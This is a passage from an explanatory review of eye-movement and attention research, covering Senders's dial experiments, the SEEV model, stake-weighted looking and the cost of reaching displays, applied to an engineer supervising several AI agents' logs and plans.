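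People looked at fast pointers whether the pointers were moving towards the line or away from it. Someone watching for a pointer to cross the line would worry less about one that is moving away. Perhaps movement attracts the eye regardless of what it means. Or perhaps a pointer moving away has often just crossed the line, and the person who watched it cross has not yet looked elsewhere.

### Does looking at the right dial help?

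People who looked at the right dial when a crossing occurred tended to detect more crossings. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, analysed the same 86 students. They scored each person on the percentage of crossings for which the person looked at the dial within half a second of the crossing. This score correlated at 0.78 with the percentage of crossings the person detected.

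For individual crossings, the correlation between looking and pressing was only 0.31. People looked at the correct dial for 65% of the crossings but failed to press in time for 39% of those. They may have seen the pointer without reacting to it, reacted too late, or looked away just before it crossed. When they did not look at the dial, they still pressed at the right time in 28% of cases.

Peripheral vision may account for some of these presses, and luck for others. One key served all six dials and a pointer crossed about once a second, so a press meant for one dial could easily count as a hit on another. The correlation of 0.78 also doesn't prove that scanning the dials better improved detection. An alert or motivated person will probably both look around more and press more reliably.

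The students detected about half of the crossings, improving from 47.5% in their first video to 51.2% in their last. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they caught 31%, compared with at least 47% on each of the others. They checked this dial far more often than the theorem requires, but still only about once every four and a half seconds, so a crossing could easily happen between looks, with little movement to reveal it.

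### The position of the fast dials

The seven videos used the same six bandwidths in different positions. In the first layout, the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel. In the seventh, they were in opposite corners and the two slowest were in the middle. The researchers had ranked the layouts by how far the eyes would have to travel to catch every crossing.

With the fast dials in the middle (the first layout), the slope was 1.00, and the fastest dial got 4.3 times as many glances as the slowest. With the fast dials in the corners (the seventh layout), the slope was 0.44 and the ratio was 1.7. Detection differed less, at 52.9% for the first layout and 48.1% for the seventh. The slopes did not follow the ranking exactly, since the fifth layout had the lowest slope (0.38) and the sixth had a slope of 0.66.

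Neighbouring dials were only about 11° apart and opposite corners about 24°, distances the eyes can cover in a fraction of a second. Eisma and colleagues conclude that people avoid long eye movements. But people may simply prefer to look at the middle of a screen, and these layouts can't separate the two explanations because the central positions also save the most eye travel.

The slope of 0.64 is an average over seven arrangements, not a constant of human vision. Senders did not report where he put his dials, so layout could explain part of the difference between his four-dial and six-dial results.

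### What happens when people can see only one dial?

If people know where to look because they have learned which dials are fast, they shouldn't need to see the other dials to choose the next one. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested this with 33 students and the same seven videos, cut to 60 seconds each. Every student watched the set twice, once with all six dials visible and once through a circular window about 8° wide that followed their gaze. Everything outside the window was plain grey. The window was slightly larger than a dial, so they could see only the one they were looking at.

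| Measure | All dials visible | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of glance rate against bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Slope of attention share, in percentage points per Hz | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| Crossings detected | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| False presses per second | 0.117 | 0.059 |

The window cut the glance-rate slope by 80%. Even the student who did best with the window had a slope of 0.34, below the average slope when all dials were visible.

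Part of that fall occurred because people stayed longer on each dial and made fewer glances in all with the window. Fewer glances mean smaller differences between dials, even if the glances are divided in the same proportions. Attention share is a fairer measure because the total time is fixed, and its slope still fell substantially, by 59%. The fastest dial got about 15 percentage points more of the time than the slowest when all dials were visible, but only about 6 more with the window.

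The detection scores also need careful interpretation, because people pressed the space bar less often with the window (0.37 times per second, compared with 0.59 without it). They made fewer false presses as well as fewer correct ones, so they may have become more reluctant to press in addition to seeing less.

With all dials visible, people again tended to be looking at a dial while its pointer was moving fast. With the window, this tendency almost disappeared, which is the clearest evidence that motion in peripheral vision draws people's gaze. Pointers close to the line still held more attention than others, though the effect was weaker. That effect doesn't require peripheral vision, because a person can look at a dial, see that the pointer is close to crossing, and keep watching.

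The layout still made a difference with the window, so seeing the dials in the periphery can't be the only reason people do better when the fast ones are in the middle.

### Learned expectation or motion in the corner of the eye?

Senders held that an experienced observer must have learned something about the signals to "look where looking is needed". The expectancy term in the SEEV model rests on the same idea. If that is right, people look more often at signals that change faster because of what they have already learned about the signals.

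Eisma and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that much of the link is a by-product of motion. High-bandwidth pointers spend more of their time moving fast, and people look at those dials more often because they see the movement from the corner of the eye. They would do this even if they didn't know which dials were usually fast. The theory accounts for how quickly novices in the 2018 replication began to favour the fast dials. It also fits their poor memory. When the researchers blanked the screen after each video and asked which side of its line each pointer had been on, the students were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better than chance at naming the next dial that would need a press.

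Senders tried to rule out peripheral vision by spacing his dials widely and giving them thin pointers that would be hard to read without looking straight at them. But in 1955 he and two colleagues had found that people could almost perfectly tell apart dial settings that differed by 45°, even when the dial was 40° from the line of sight. His six dials were only 12° apart, so his participants could probably detect a good deal of movement without looking directly at a dial.

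Within each minute of the 2023 experiment, people shifted their attention towards the faster dials, which suggests they were learning. Between the first and last 15 seconds, the slope of attention share rose from 28.4 to 35.7 percentage points per Hz with all dials visible, and from 10.0 to 16.3 with the window. People in the window condition couldn't see movement on the hidden dials, so they had presumably begun to remember which dials were busy.

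The main objection to the motion theory is that the students had little practice. They spent seven minutes with the window, and the dials changed places every minute, so what they learned about one layout didn't help them with the next. Senders's undergraduates practised for 30 hours. Eisma and colleagues accept that expectations could strengthen with more exposure, and they propose an experiment with a single layout and hours of practice spread over days or weeks.

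Senders's trained students and the novices could have produced the same pattern of glances, with similar slopes of 0.61 and 0.64, even if the students relied on memory and the novices on motion. The window experiment shows that novices depend heavily on peripheral vision, but it can't show that experts do, and a person who has supervised the same system for a year is closer to an expert.

### Movement on an AI supervisor's screen

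In all these experiments, the pointers on a panel had the same average position and spread, so a faster pointer also crossed its limit more often. The experiments therefore can't show whether people look at change for its own sake or because it goes with these crossings. The crossings may matter separately. In a 2005 doctoral thesis described by Eisma and colleagues, Fleetwood found that glance durations depended on how often a pointer crossed its limit as well as on bandwidth, but he had only five participants per experiment.

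How fast an AI agent's display changes may not reflect how important its output is. For example, the agent that writes tests might print hundreds of lines a minute, nearly all of them routine, while the database agent shows a short, static plan that names the wrong table. If the dial results carry over, which is an inference, people will look at the scrolling log more often than they need to, and nothing in the plan's display will draw their attention. The same applies to a finished code change with a serious error, because no movement on the page marks the error.

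The engineer can learn to ignore the log, but she may find it much harder to learn where the serious errors occur. A student in the 2018 replication saw roughly 600 crossings in ten and a half minutes, and could usually tell at once what had happened. If each agent fails once per 100 hours of work, as in the earlier example, four agents together would take 15,000 hours to produce 600 failures, which is more than seven years of full-time supervision. She will see the logs scroll every day but may see a wrong deletion only once or twice, so her expectations will probably reflect how active each agent is much more than how often it goes wrong.

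The way an engineer arranges her windows may also matter. If she keeps each agent in its own full-screen terminal, she can see only one at a time, like the students with the window. Like them, she may stay longer with each agent and respond less to activity elsewhere. This was clearly worse for monitoring dials, but it could be better or worse for monitoring logs, depending on whether the movement she no longer sees would have given her useful information.

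Sometimes a supervisor needs to notice that a display has stopped changing. An agent that has crashed or is waiting for an answer may stop printing altogether, and a supervisor whose eyes go to whatever is moving will look at the other displays instead.

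## Do people look more often where more is at stake?

People look more at a display when missing an event there would have worse consequences, at least if they know the stakes and can switch displays easily. In one experiment, students looked about nine times as much at a fan worth 0.9 points as at one worth 0.1. In cockpits the effect is harder to isolate, because the most important instruments are often also the busiest. The effect also seems weaker when people have more work than they can do and each switch takes effort.

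### The SEEV model

Researchers often predict the effect of stakes with Wickens's SEEV model. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, write it as

P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P stands for how strongly a display attracts the next look. The capital letters on the right are the display's salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the small letters are weights for how much each influences the observer. Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking. A simulated observer chooses where to look about three times a second, and the chance of choosing a display is its P divided by the sum of all the Ps.

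Gore and colleagues built the equation into MIDAS, software that simulates a person at work in a cockpit. The analyst who sets up the simulation scores the salience of an event from 1, for a change that doesn't brighten the display, to 4, for flashing. The software calculates effort from the angle between the display the simulated person is looking at and the one they might look at next, and angles of 90° or more get the maximum score of 1.

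The analyst rates expectancy as none, low, moderate or high, and the software converts these ratings to 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1. An altimeter in a steady descent scores zero even though its reading keeps changing, because the pilot knows how it will change.

To calculate a display's value, the analyst multiplies each task's importance by the display's relevance to that task and adds the results. In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The main flight display has relevances of 0 and 0.4, so its value is 0.08.

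An older version of the model multiplies expectancy and value instead of adding them. Byrne and Kirlik (2004), in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, give it as

P = s·S − ef·EF + (ex·EX × v·V)

The table applies both versions to three of the engineer's channels. The scores are invented, and every weight is 1.

| Channel | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | P, adding | Share of looks | P, multiplying | Share of looks |
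|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test agent's log | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 35% | 0.28 | 40% |
| Database agent's log | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.30 | 38% | 0.34 | 49% |
| Spending chart | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 26% | 0.08 | 11% |

The spending chart's total climbs steadily, so it rarely shows anything new, but an overrun would be expensive. The adding version predicts that the chart will get about a quarter of the looks, and the multiplying version predicts about a ninth. If the chart's expectancy fell to zero, the multiplying version would predict no looks at it, while the adding version would still predict 24%.

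Multiplying a display's importance by the chance that something will happen there is closer to how the ideal observer in Carbonell's model chooses where to look. If people add the two instead, they look too often at important displays where nothing is likely to happen, and at busy displays where little is at stake.

### How well does SEEV predict where pilots look?

Byrne and Kirlik summarise four early experiments in which Wickens and his co-workers tested the model on well-trained pilots. Wickens's team used only expectancy and value, assuming that salience and effort matter little to experts. In the first two experiments, which compared flights with and without instructions from air traffic control, the model accounted for about 80% of the variation in where pilots looked (a correlation of about 0.89). In the other two, one of which varied the amount of traffic, it accounted for about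 95% (a correlation of about 0.97).

*NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) compared the model's predictions with pilots' scanning in a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. The correlation between predicted and actual attention was 0.85, so the model accounted for about 72% of the variation. Pilots of an automated aircraft spend much of their time supervising, which makes this test more relevant to AI oversight than one with pilots who fly by hand. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman and McCarley, 2017) also reports that SEEV predicts attention well when people supervise several displays, whether or not they also have other tasks.

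None of these correlations shows that value itself makes people look more often. An instrument's movement, its importance or both could explain why people look at it often, as with Fitts's pilots.

A model that multiplies expectancy by value can fit pilots' looking well without showing that value matters. Suppose three instruments score 1, 2 and 3 for expectancy and also 1, 2 and 3 for value. The products are 1, 4 and 9. Expectancy alone correlates with those products at 0.99, so a model that left value out would predict the pilots' looking almost equally well. These studies run this risk because analysts usually score both factors by ranking the displays with small whole numbers. To measure the effect of value alone, researchers have to change the stakes without changing how busy each display is.

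### Experiments that set the stakes directly

In *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy* (2019), Bao, Fang and colleagues asked 14 students to watch the speeds of four ventilation fans in a simulated subway fire. All four speeds changed every second. When a fan exceeded 80% of its rated speed, the student had one second to press that fan's key. The students knew beforehand how many points each fan was worth, and they practised twice before the five-minute test.

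| Points for a correct response | Share of looking | Overloads caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 8.5% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 34.8% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 51.0% | 89% |

The students largely neglected the two fans worth the fewest points. If all four fans overloaded equally often, the students caught slightly less than half of the overloads but collected about two thirds of the available points. Bao and colleagues do not report how often each fan overloaded, so those rates may have contributed to the differences between fans.

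The researchers' formula for dividing attention predicted shares that had a 0.998 correlation with where the students looked, but that figure is based on only four data points. The simpler rule of dividing attention in proportion to the points each fan was worth would give 5%, 15%, 35% and 45%, which has a 0.98 correlation with the same data. The formula also predicts that the most valuable fan would get 22 times as much attention as the least valuable one. The actual ratio was about nine, the same as the ratio of their points.

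Byrne and Kirlik varied how much was at stake on each gauge and how fast it moved. Fifteen students watched four gauges with the same bandwidths as Senders's four dials (0.08 to 0.64 Hz) and pressed a key whenever a pointer left its safe range. Each gauge was worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. Students gained a gauge's points for a correct press and lost them for a miss or a false alarm. They did eight five-minute trials a day for five days, and the best scorer in each group of five won $50.

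The correlation between a gauge's speed (its bandwidth) and its alarm rate differed by group. It was 1 in one group, where faster gauges always had more alarms, and 0.75 or 0.25 in the others. This design can help show whether people look at fast pointers because they move or because they cross their limits more often, a question the last section left open.

When bandwidth predicted alarms perfectly, both bandwidth and points influenced where the students looked. Bandwidth appeared to matter more on the last day than on the first, while the influence of points did not change. When the correlation between bandwidth and alarms was only 0.25, bandwidth had a small influence on the first day and no detectable influence on the last. These students apparently learned to ignore fast movement because it predicted alarms poorly. By the last day, points seemed to guide where they looked instead, although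 bandwidth and points together no longer explained a statistically significant part of the variation.

At a correlation of 0.75, the points had no detectable influence on the first day or the last. Byrne and Kirlik suggest that these students were still struggling to use a clue that was right most of the time, and so were less able to attend to the stakes. If they are right, this matters for AI oversight, where a busy log is probably only a partly reliable sign of trouble. But five students per group is too few to establish it, and these were interim results from half of the planned participants. The study also did not fully separate speed from stakes, since for one student in each group the points rose exactly in step with bandwidth.

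Adding bandwidth and points gave better predictions of the students' looking than multiplying them did in all six comparisons (three groups, each early and late in training). This counts against the older form of SEEV, but the test put multiplication at a disadvantage. The product could differ 64-fold between two gauges on the same screen, while under the square-root rule visits would differ only eightfold. Also, where bandwidth predicted alarms poorly, a sensible observer would multiply the points by the alarm rate instead of the bandwidth.

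### Stakes and uncertainty together

Other researchers have studied stakes in tasks where people steer through a scene by sight. Like Senders, they assume that uncertainty grows after each look. They set out to test a model in which a person does several small tasks at once, such as staying on a path and avoiding obstacles, and looks next wherever the combination of uncertainty and reward is greatest.

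In *The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements* (Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues, 2012), people drove in a simulator while following another car at a set distance and holding an exact speed. The experimenters told them which task to put first. On some drives, their own car's speed varied randomly, so old speedometer readings were less reliable. Drivers watched the speedometer more closely on those drives, but only if holding the speed had priority.

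Tong, Zohar and Hayhoe (2017), in *Control of gaze while walking*, found a similar pattern in a virtual room. Twelve people walked along a curved path among 12 floating red cubes and 12 floating blue spheres. Depending on the trial, they had to avoid the cubes, collect the spheres, do both or just follow the path. The objects either stayed still or drifted at random. When they drifted, a walker who looked away could no longer be sure where they were.

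When people had to avoid the cubes, they looked at them about 8 times per trial if the cubes were still and 11 times if the cubes drifted. When the cubes didn't matter, people looked at them about 6 times either way. Drifting raised looks at the spheres from 11 to 13, again only when the spheres mattered. With 12 people, the sizes of these increases are uncertain (the p-values were 0.02 and 0.04), but the results of the driving experiment were in the same direction.

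Tong and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people walked among real pedestrians. Some pedestrians occasionally veered towards the walker, and others occasionally stopped. Both events were about equally noticeable, but people looked more often at the pedestrians who might walk into them, and did so before anything happened. The difference in stakes came from the risk of a collision, as the experimenters hadn't assigned any points.

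The results from driving and walking look more like multiplying uncertainty by stakes than adding the two, because extra uncertainty drew no extra looks when the object didn't matter. They may still be compatible with Byrne and Kirlik's gauge experiment, where every gauge mattered at least a little because even the lowest-value one was worth one point. Perhaps uncertainty draws looks only when a display is relevant, and people then roughly add any further difference in stakes. This is only a possible explanation, because no experiment here covered the whole range from worthless to very valuable.

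Gating may also explain why movement drew the eye so strongly in the dial experiments but not in the virtual room. Any pointer on the panel could require a key press, so every movement was relevant. This suggests that a scrolling log will attract few extra looks from the engineer if she isn't responsible for that agent. If she is, even routine scrolling may draw her eye, because it could indicate a problem.

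Telling people that one thing matters can apparently also make them look around more in general. When people had to avoid only the cubes, they looked at the spheres about 7.5 times per trial, compared with fewer than 5 when they only followed the path. According to the review *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, reward and uncertainty predict how the overall pattern of looking changes, but they may not predict each shift of gaze.

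### Models that learn where to look

In SEEV, an analyst has to decide how much each display is worth. Some newer models learn where to look by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually favours the actions that pay best. The result is a policy, a rule that selects an action for each situation. The program judges a situation by the rewards it can expect from there on:

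value now = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next situation

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. Because later rewards still count, a look that earns nothing by itself can be worthwhile if it leads to better actions later.

Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, built such a model of a driver who also uses a screen in the car. One program learns to drive and another learns to find items on the screen. A third learns which of the two should control where the driver looks. While the driver looks at the screen, the model's estimate of the car's position becomes less certain, so the expected reward from driving falls. The expected reward from the search rises as the search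 nears completion. At some point, looking back at the road becomes the better choice.

The length of a glance emerges from training rather than being programmed in. The model's glances at the screen are longer on straight roads than in curves. With lane-centring assistance, which helps steer the car, the expected reward from driving falls more slowly and the glances lengthen.

Jokinen and colleagues compared the model with laboratory data and recordings of drivers on real roads. In the laboratory data, it reproduced the effects of driving speed, screen layout and type of search on glance length. In the road recordings, it reproduced how drivers changed their glances when they used lane assistance at different speeds. These results are good evidence that people adjust their looking to the risk of looking away, but weaker evidence that they do so by maximising reward, because the researchers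 choose the reward that the model maximises. The model's "optimal" behaviour is also not necessarily safe, because it only makes the best of a driver's limited eyes and memory once the driver has decided to use the screen.

*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* produces a similar switch without a learned reward. In its model, a driver has preferences, such as staying in the lane, and chooses actions that serve those preferences or reduce uncertainty. As the driver becomes less certain of the car's position, the value of looking away changes little at first, then falls sharply once leaving the lane becomes a real possibility. Because two different theories can account for the same behaviour, the success of either is limited evidence that it is correct.

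*CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to play three Atari games. The program sees one patch of the screen at a time, from a grid of 25, and keeps the last four in memory. At each step it chooses a move and a place to look. Its reward is the game's points minus penalties for large eye movements and for pausing the game.

Without pausing, the program scored 495 in *Asterix* and 5,112 in *H.E.R.O.*, not far below non-expert people, who scored 620 and 6,087. In *Seaquest* it scored 20, while they scored 156. Maps of where it looked overall resembled human maps in the early part of a game, but it did not look at things in the same order as people. It often missed approaching enemies that people had looked at in advance. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to people's understanding of what is about to happen, and say the program's lack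 of peripheral vision may also contribute.

A map of total looking can hide very different ways of scanning, and so can the cockpit tests of SEEV, which compared total attention to each area. Two supervisors could each spend 40% of an hour on the database agent's log, one in short checks throughout and the other in the first 24 minutes. Their totals would be identical, but the second supervisor would leave the log unwatched for the remaining 36 minutes.

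### What people choose when they are overloaded

In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude, which they knew mattered more, and crashed into the Everglades. Wickens and colleagues cite the accident in their 2015 paper on how overloaded people choose between tasks they can't do at the same time. Their model, Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM), is related to SEEV but predicts task switches instead of shifts of gaze. In the model, people prefer to stay with their current task, and a waiting task becomes more attractive if it is easy, interesting, important or salient.

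Wickens and colleagues used 31 experiments to estimate how people choose between tasks. Their firmest result is that people stayed with the task they were doing about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval, 58 to 62%). When the tasks differed in difficulty, people picked the easier one 63% of the time, plus or minus five percentage points.

Only three studies tested priority, and the strength of its effect varied between them. In one, when instructions emphasised driving, people preferred steering to dialling a phone about 67% of the time. In a flight simulation, priority affected how long pilots stayed with a task but not necessarily how likely they were to switch to it. In the third, with four competing tasks, priority had a small effect on people's choices.

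The most direct comparison comes from three experiments by Robert Gutzwiller, in which overloaded people chose among four tasks. They favored a salient, easy task over one they rated as more interesting and more important. The result doesn't show how much salience, ease, interest and importance each contributed. In another study, though, people preferred search databases they found more engaging to ones they found easier.

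So priority may well influence overloaded people less than ease and salience do, but nobody has measured how much less. Wickens and colleagues did not think there was enough evidence to give priority, interest or salience a numerical weight in the model. In many of the experiments, people also chose between simple laboratory tasks in a second or less. Someone deciding whether to spend 20 minutes on a code review may weigh the stakes more carefully.

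The pilots in the SEEV studies matched their attention to the stakes more closely than these overloaded people did, perhaps because the pilots were experts and glancing at an instrument takes almost no effort. Wickens and colleagues note that experts' scanning is closer to the ideal than that of less skilled people. An engineer who opens an agent's transcript, finds her place and judges a change is closer to switching tasks than to glancing at a dial. This comparison is an inference, but if it holds, she may not turn to the database agent first even when she knows it matters most.

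Suppose the test agent's row turns yellow with a question she can answer in five seconds, while the database agent's long plan is still unread in another window. The question is easy to notice and easy to answer, so she will probably answer it first. Doing this once does little harm, and it gets an idle agent working again. But with several agents, the next question may arrive before she has opened the plan, and each question will seem sensible to answer first.

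## How does the effort of reaching a display change how often people check it?

People tend to look at a display less often when it takes more effort to reach, and they rely more on what they remember of it. In a virtual-reality copying task, people held about one piece of information in memory between looks when the model they were copying was in line with their workspace, and about two when it was 135° away. Even when checking took only a click, people sometimes trusted a faulty memory instead. In most of these experiments, the information stayed the same between looks. An AI agent's log keeps changing, so a supervisor who relies on memory takes a bigger risk than the participants did.

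### Four kinds of access cost

The engineer with four agents may have to make four kinds of effort to check their output. She moves her eyes to read another row on the same screen, and turns her head or chair to read a second monitor. She has to walk to a screen in another room, and click or press keys to bring up a log hidden behind another window.

Clicking to open the hidden log takes far less physical effort than walking to the other room, but in both cases the engineer sees nothing on the display until she makes that effort. A second monitor at the edge of her vision, however, can attract her attention with a flash or a change of colour.

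### The effort curve

*Information Access Effort* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) describes how the effort of looking from one source of information to another might grow with the angle between them. Within about 3°, people can take in both sources without moving their eyes. From there to about 20 to 25°, they have to move their eyes, which takes little effort, though longer movements take more. Beyond that, they have to turn their head and eventually their body, and effort rises more steeply.

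On a monitor 60 cm away, 3° is about 3 cm, and 20 to 25° is 22 to 28 cm. An engineer facing the middle of a 24-inch monitor can therefore look at nearly all of it by moving only her eyes. The centre of a second monitor of the same size beside it is about 40° away, so she will normally turn her head to look at it. The 3° zone is probably smaller for a dense log, because of crowding.

The effort term in SEEV also grows with angle, but the shape of the curve is uncertain. Warden and colleagues note that earlier studies found inconsistent trends. Direction may matter too, since some of those studies found that looking up or down took more effort than looking sideways.

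### What a required look costs

Warden and colleagues tested the curve with 26 students wearing a HoloLens 2, a Microsoft headset that overlays images on the real room. In the easier task, students watched a cross at the left edge of a virtual display until a two-digit number appeared 2°, 16°, 32° or 50° to the right, then pressed one of two keys to indicate whether the number was below or above 45. In the harder task, they saw one number on the left and another on the right, and judged whether the two differed by more or less than 37.

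Over the whole range, separation had no statistically significant effect on speed or accuracy in either task, although the researchers had expected wide separations to make people slower and less accurate. Errors increased between 2° and 16°, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.048). Head movements became much more frequent at wide angles, especially between 32° and 50°. At 50° the number was initially outside the headset's field of view, so students had to turn their heads to see it.

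Warden and colleagues suggest that head movements prevented the expected loss. At 16° the students mostly moved only their eyes, and may often have looked too far from the number to read it well. At 32° they turned their heads and saw it clearly. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers recorded only the total head movements for each separation, so they couldn't check whether students answered more accurately on the trials where they turned their heads.

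The students had to answer every trial, so the experiment measured how required looks affected their performance, not how often they would have looked if they could have skipped some. They also did many trials in a row at the same separation, so they knew how far away the next number would be. The session lasted about half an hour, too short to show whether people who turn their heads all day start to avoid doing so.

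Looks that people are required to make can take longer in other set-ups. In *Visual Transitions around Tabletops in Mixed Reality*, Perelman, Dubois and colleagues had 12 men look back and forth between a table-sized screen and virtual displays, reading a word aloud each time. The men found words faster on the display in front of them than on the one at their side. The side display required larger head turns and appeared at a more awkward angle, either of which could have slowed them down.

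Switching between windows can also slow people down. Pavanatto, Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual monitors vs. physical monitors*, gave 27 people an office task that drew on six windows. People took 14% longer when they swiped between three desktops on one laptop screen than when they used three monitors side by side. Accuracy was about the same, at roughly 82%. They agreed much more strongly that it was hard to go back and forth between windows when they used the laptop (3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.8 for the three monitors). The laptop screen was also smaller than the monitors, which may account for part of the difference. Here too, people needed the information to answer the questions, so they had little reason to skip checking a window.

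### When people can choose whether to look

In a copying task, a person copies a pattern and can either look back at the original at any time or work from memory. Researchers can make the original harder to reach and measure how much people copy between looks.

In a 1995 experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, people copied a model pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They typically looked at the model once for a block's colour and again for its position, although remembering both would have saved a look. According to *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, by Gray, Sims and colleagues, they looked at the model slightly less often when seeing it required a head movement instead of an eye movement.

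*When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory* (Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre, 2021) varied the angle more widely. In virtual reality, 24 people copied arrangements of eight objects, fetching one at a time. The model arrangement was 0°, 45°, 90° or 135° from the workspace. To place an object correctly, people needed two features, what it was and where it went. An eye tracker showed how many features they used before they looked at the model again.

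At 0°, people used only one feature between looks at the model about 60% of the time. At 135°, this fell to less than 30%, and nearly half the time they used two. They used four features about 1% of the time at 0° and 10% at 135°. The average rose steadily with the angle, from about one feature to about two. Eight objects have 16 features, so people would look at the model roughly 8 times instead of 16.

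People could have relied on memory even more, since working memory holds about four items in typical laboratory tests. At every angle, people finished sooner when they remembered more between looks, although the benefit levelled off after two or three features. So they seem to have looked more often than was efficient, especially when looking was easy.

In *Acquisition vs. Memorization Trade-Offs Are Modulated by Walking Distance and Pattern Complexity* (Hardiess, Basten and Mallot, 2011), 48 participants copied patterns of six coloured blocks by walking between the model pattern, a supply of blocks and a workspace, carrying one block at a time. The three stations stood at the corners of a triangle, each inside a box that hid it from the other two. The corners were 2.25 m apart for half the participants and 4.5 m apart for the others. Half of each group copied simple patterns and half copied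 complex ones.

| Average per pattern | 2.25 m apart | 4.5 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the model, simple patterns | 2.28 | 2.08 |
| Visits to the model, complex patterns | 3.19 | 2.77 |
| Blocks placed from memory after the first visit, simple patterns | 2.57 | 3.20 |
| Blocks placed from memory after the first visit, complex patterns | 1.54 | 2.18 |

With the longer walk, people placed more blocks from memory before going back. They also made 9 to 13% fewer visits, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Complexity had a larger effect, as people visited complex models at least a third more often than simple ones, presumably because they could remember less of them.

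Doubling the walk may have changed little because even the shorter walk discouraged looking. People looked separately for colour and position for about 35% of the blocks in Ballard's on-screen task, but for less than 2% in the walking task. The tasks differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that having to walk at all matters more than whether the walk is two metres or four.

### Small steps on a screen

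A few seconds at a keyboard can have a similar effect. Gray and Fu (2004) had people program a simulated video recorder, with the details of each show (channel, day, start and end times) in a window just below it. One group could see the details all the time. A second group had to move the mouse to a grey box and click to see the details underneath. A third had to memorise the details before starting.

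As the effort of reaching the information rose, people with the recorder made more errors and needed more attempts to reach the required standard. Some had apparently relied on imperfect memory to save a second or so at a time, when they could have checked the correct details with a small action such as a click or an eye movement. This is more worrying than the walking result, where longer distances did not lead to more errors.

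Distance on a screen and waiting time also affect how often people check. In *Regulating Memory Use* (2026), people copied a model made of bars, which they could see only while the mouse pointer was over it. How many bars they placed per visit depended on how far away the model was on the screen. Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues (2024) report in *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* that in earlier studies, a delay before the model appeared led people to look less and remember more. A log that takes several seconds to load may therefore discourage checking even if it opens with one click.

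### Do people save time or effort?

According to Gray and colleagues' soft constraints hypothesis, people choose between looking and remembering in steps of about a third of a second to three seconds, and tend to pick whichever is quicker. Forgetting adds time because they then have to look again. The rival minimum memory hypothesis is that people avoid using memory even when looking takes longer.

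In Ballard's experiment, people relied on memory only near the end of a pattern, even though looking twice took about 3 seconds per block and looking once and remembering took 1.5. This seems to support the minimum memory hypothesis, but Gray and colleagues point out that the 1.5 seconds leaves out time spent learning the pattern, much of which people may already have learned from earlier looks. In three experiments of their own, people's choices fitted a model that minimises time.

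The physical effort of looking at a display may affect how often people check it, separately from the time it takes. Warden and colleagues found that turning the head didn't make people noticeably slower, and they suggest that drivers who fail to check the blind spot are avoiding the movement more than the delay. Their experiment didn't test this, because participants couldn't avoid looking.

Orun, Green and De Lillo (2026) tried to separate distance from speed in *Target switching in 2D and 3D visual foraging reveals trade-offs*. They used a visual foraging task, in which people search for many targets in a row. Participants were asked to collect 40 targets of two kinds, such as red squares and green circles, from among 40 other items. Collecting all of one kind first is easy on memory, but people have to pass nearby targets of the other kind and come back for them later. Switching between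 kinds shortens the route, but the researchers assume it takes more mental effort because people have to keep both kinds in mind.

| Change | People | Switches before | Switches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat screen to large virtual room | 64 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Items twice as far apart, flat screen | 68 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Pointer half as fast, flat screen | 60 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Items twice as far apart, virtual room, targets differ by colour only | 22 | 13.7 | 17.2 |
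| Items twice as far apart, virtual room, targets differ by colour and shape | 20 | 17.0 | 18.7 |

People switched more when travel was longer, which suggests they accepted extra mental effort to save distance. In the virtual room, halving the speed made no significant difference, even though it should have added about as much travel time as doubling the distance. This suggests that time wasn't all that mattered. But people could see the distances from the start and noticed the speed only once they moved. With about 20 people per experiment, the researchers may also have missed a small effect of speed.

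The evidence on distance also has weaknesses. Items that were close together were harder to tell apart, and people made more mistakes with them, so crowding may have reduced switching in the dense displays. People moved with a mouse or a joystick, so a longer route took almost no physical effort. Switching between targets is also only indirectly related to checking a display. The study shows that people trade mental effort against travel, but it doesn't show how much less often they would check a distant screen.

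Gray and colleagues point out that choosing the quickest step at each moment produces good results only if those steps add up to a good overall strategy. If they don't, people can go on performing badly. This matters for supervision whichever explanation is right, because the engineer makes the effort of clicking through to a log immediately, while the benefit may come hours later or not at all. Most of the time she will find nothing wrong, so skipping the check will usually seem right.

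### When the remembered state is out of date

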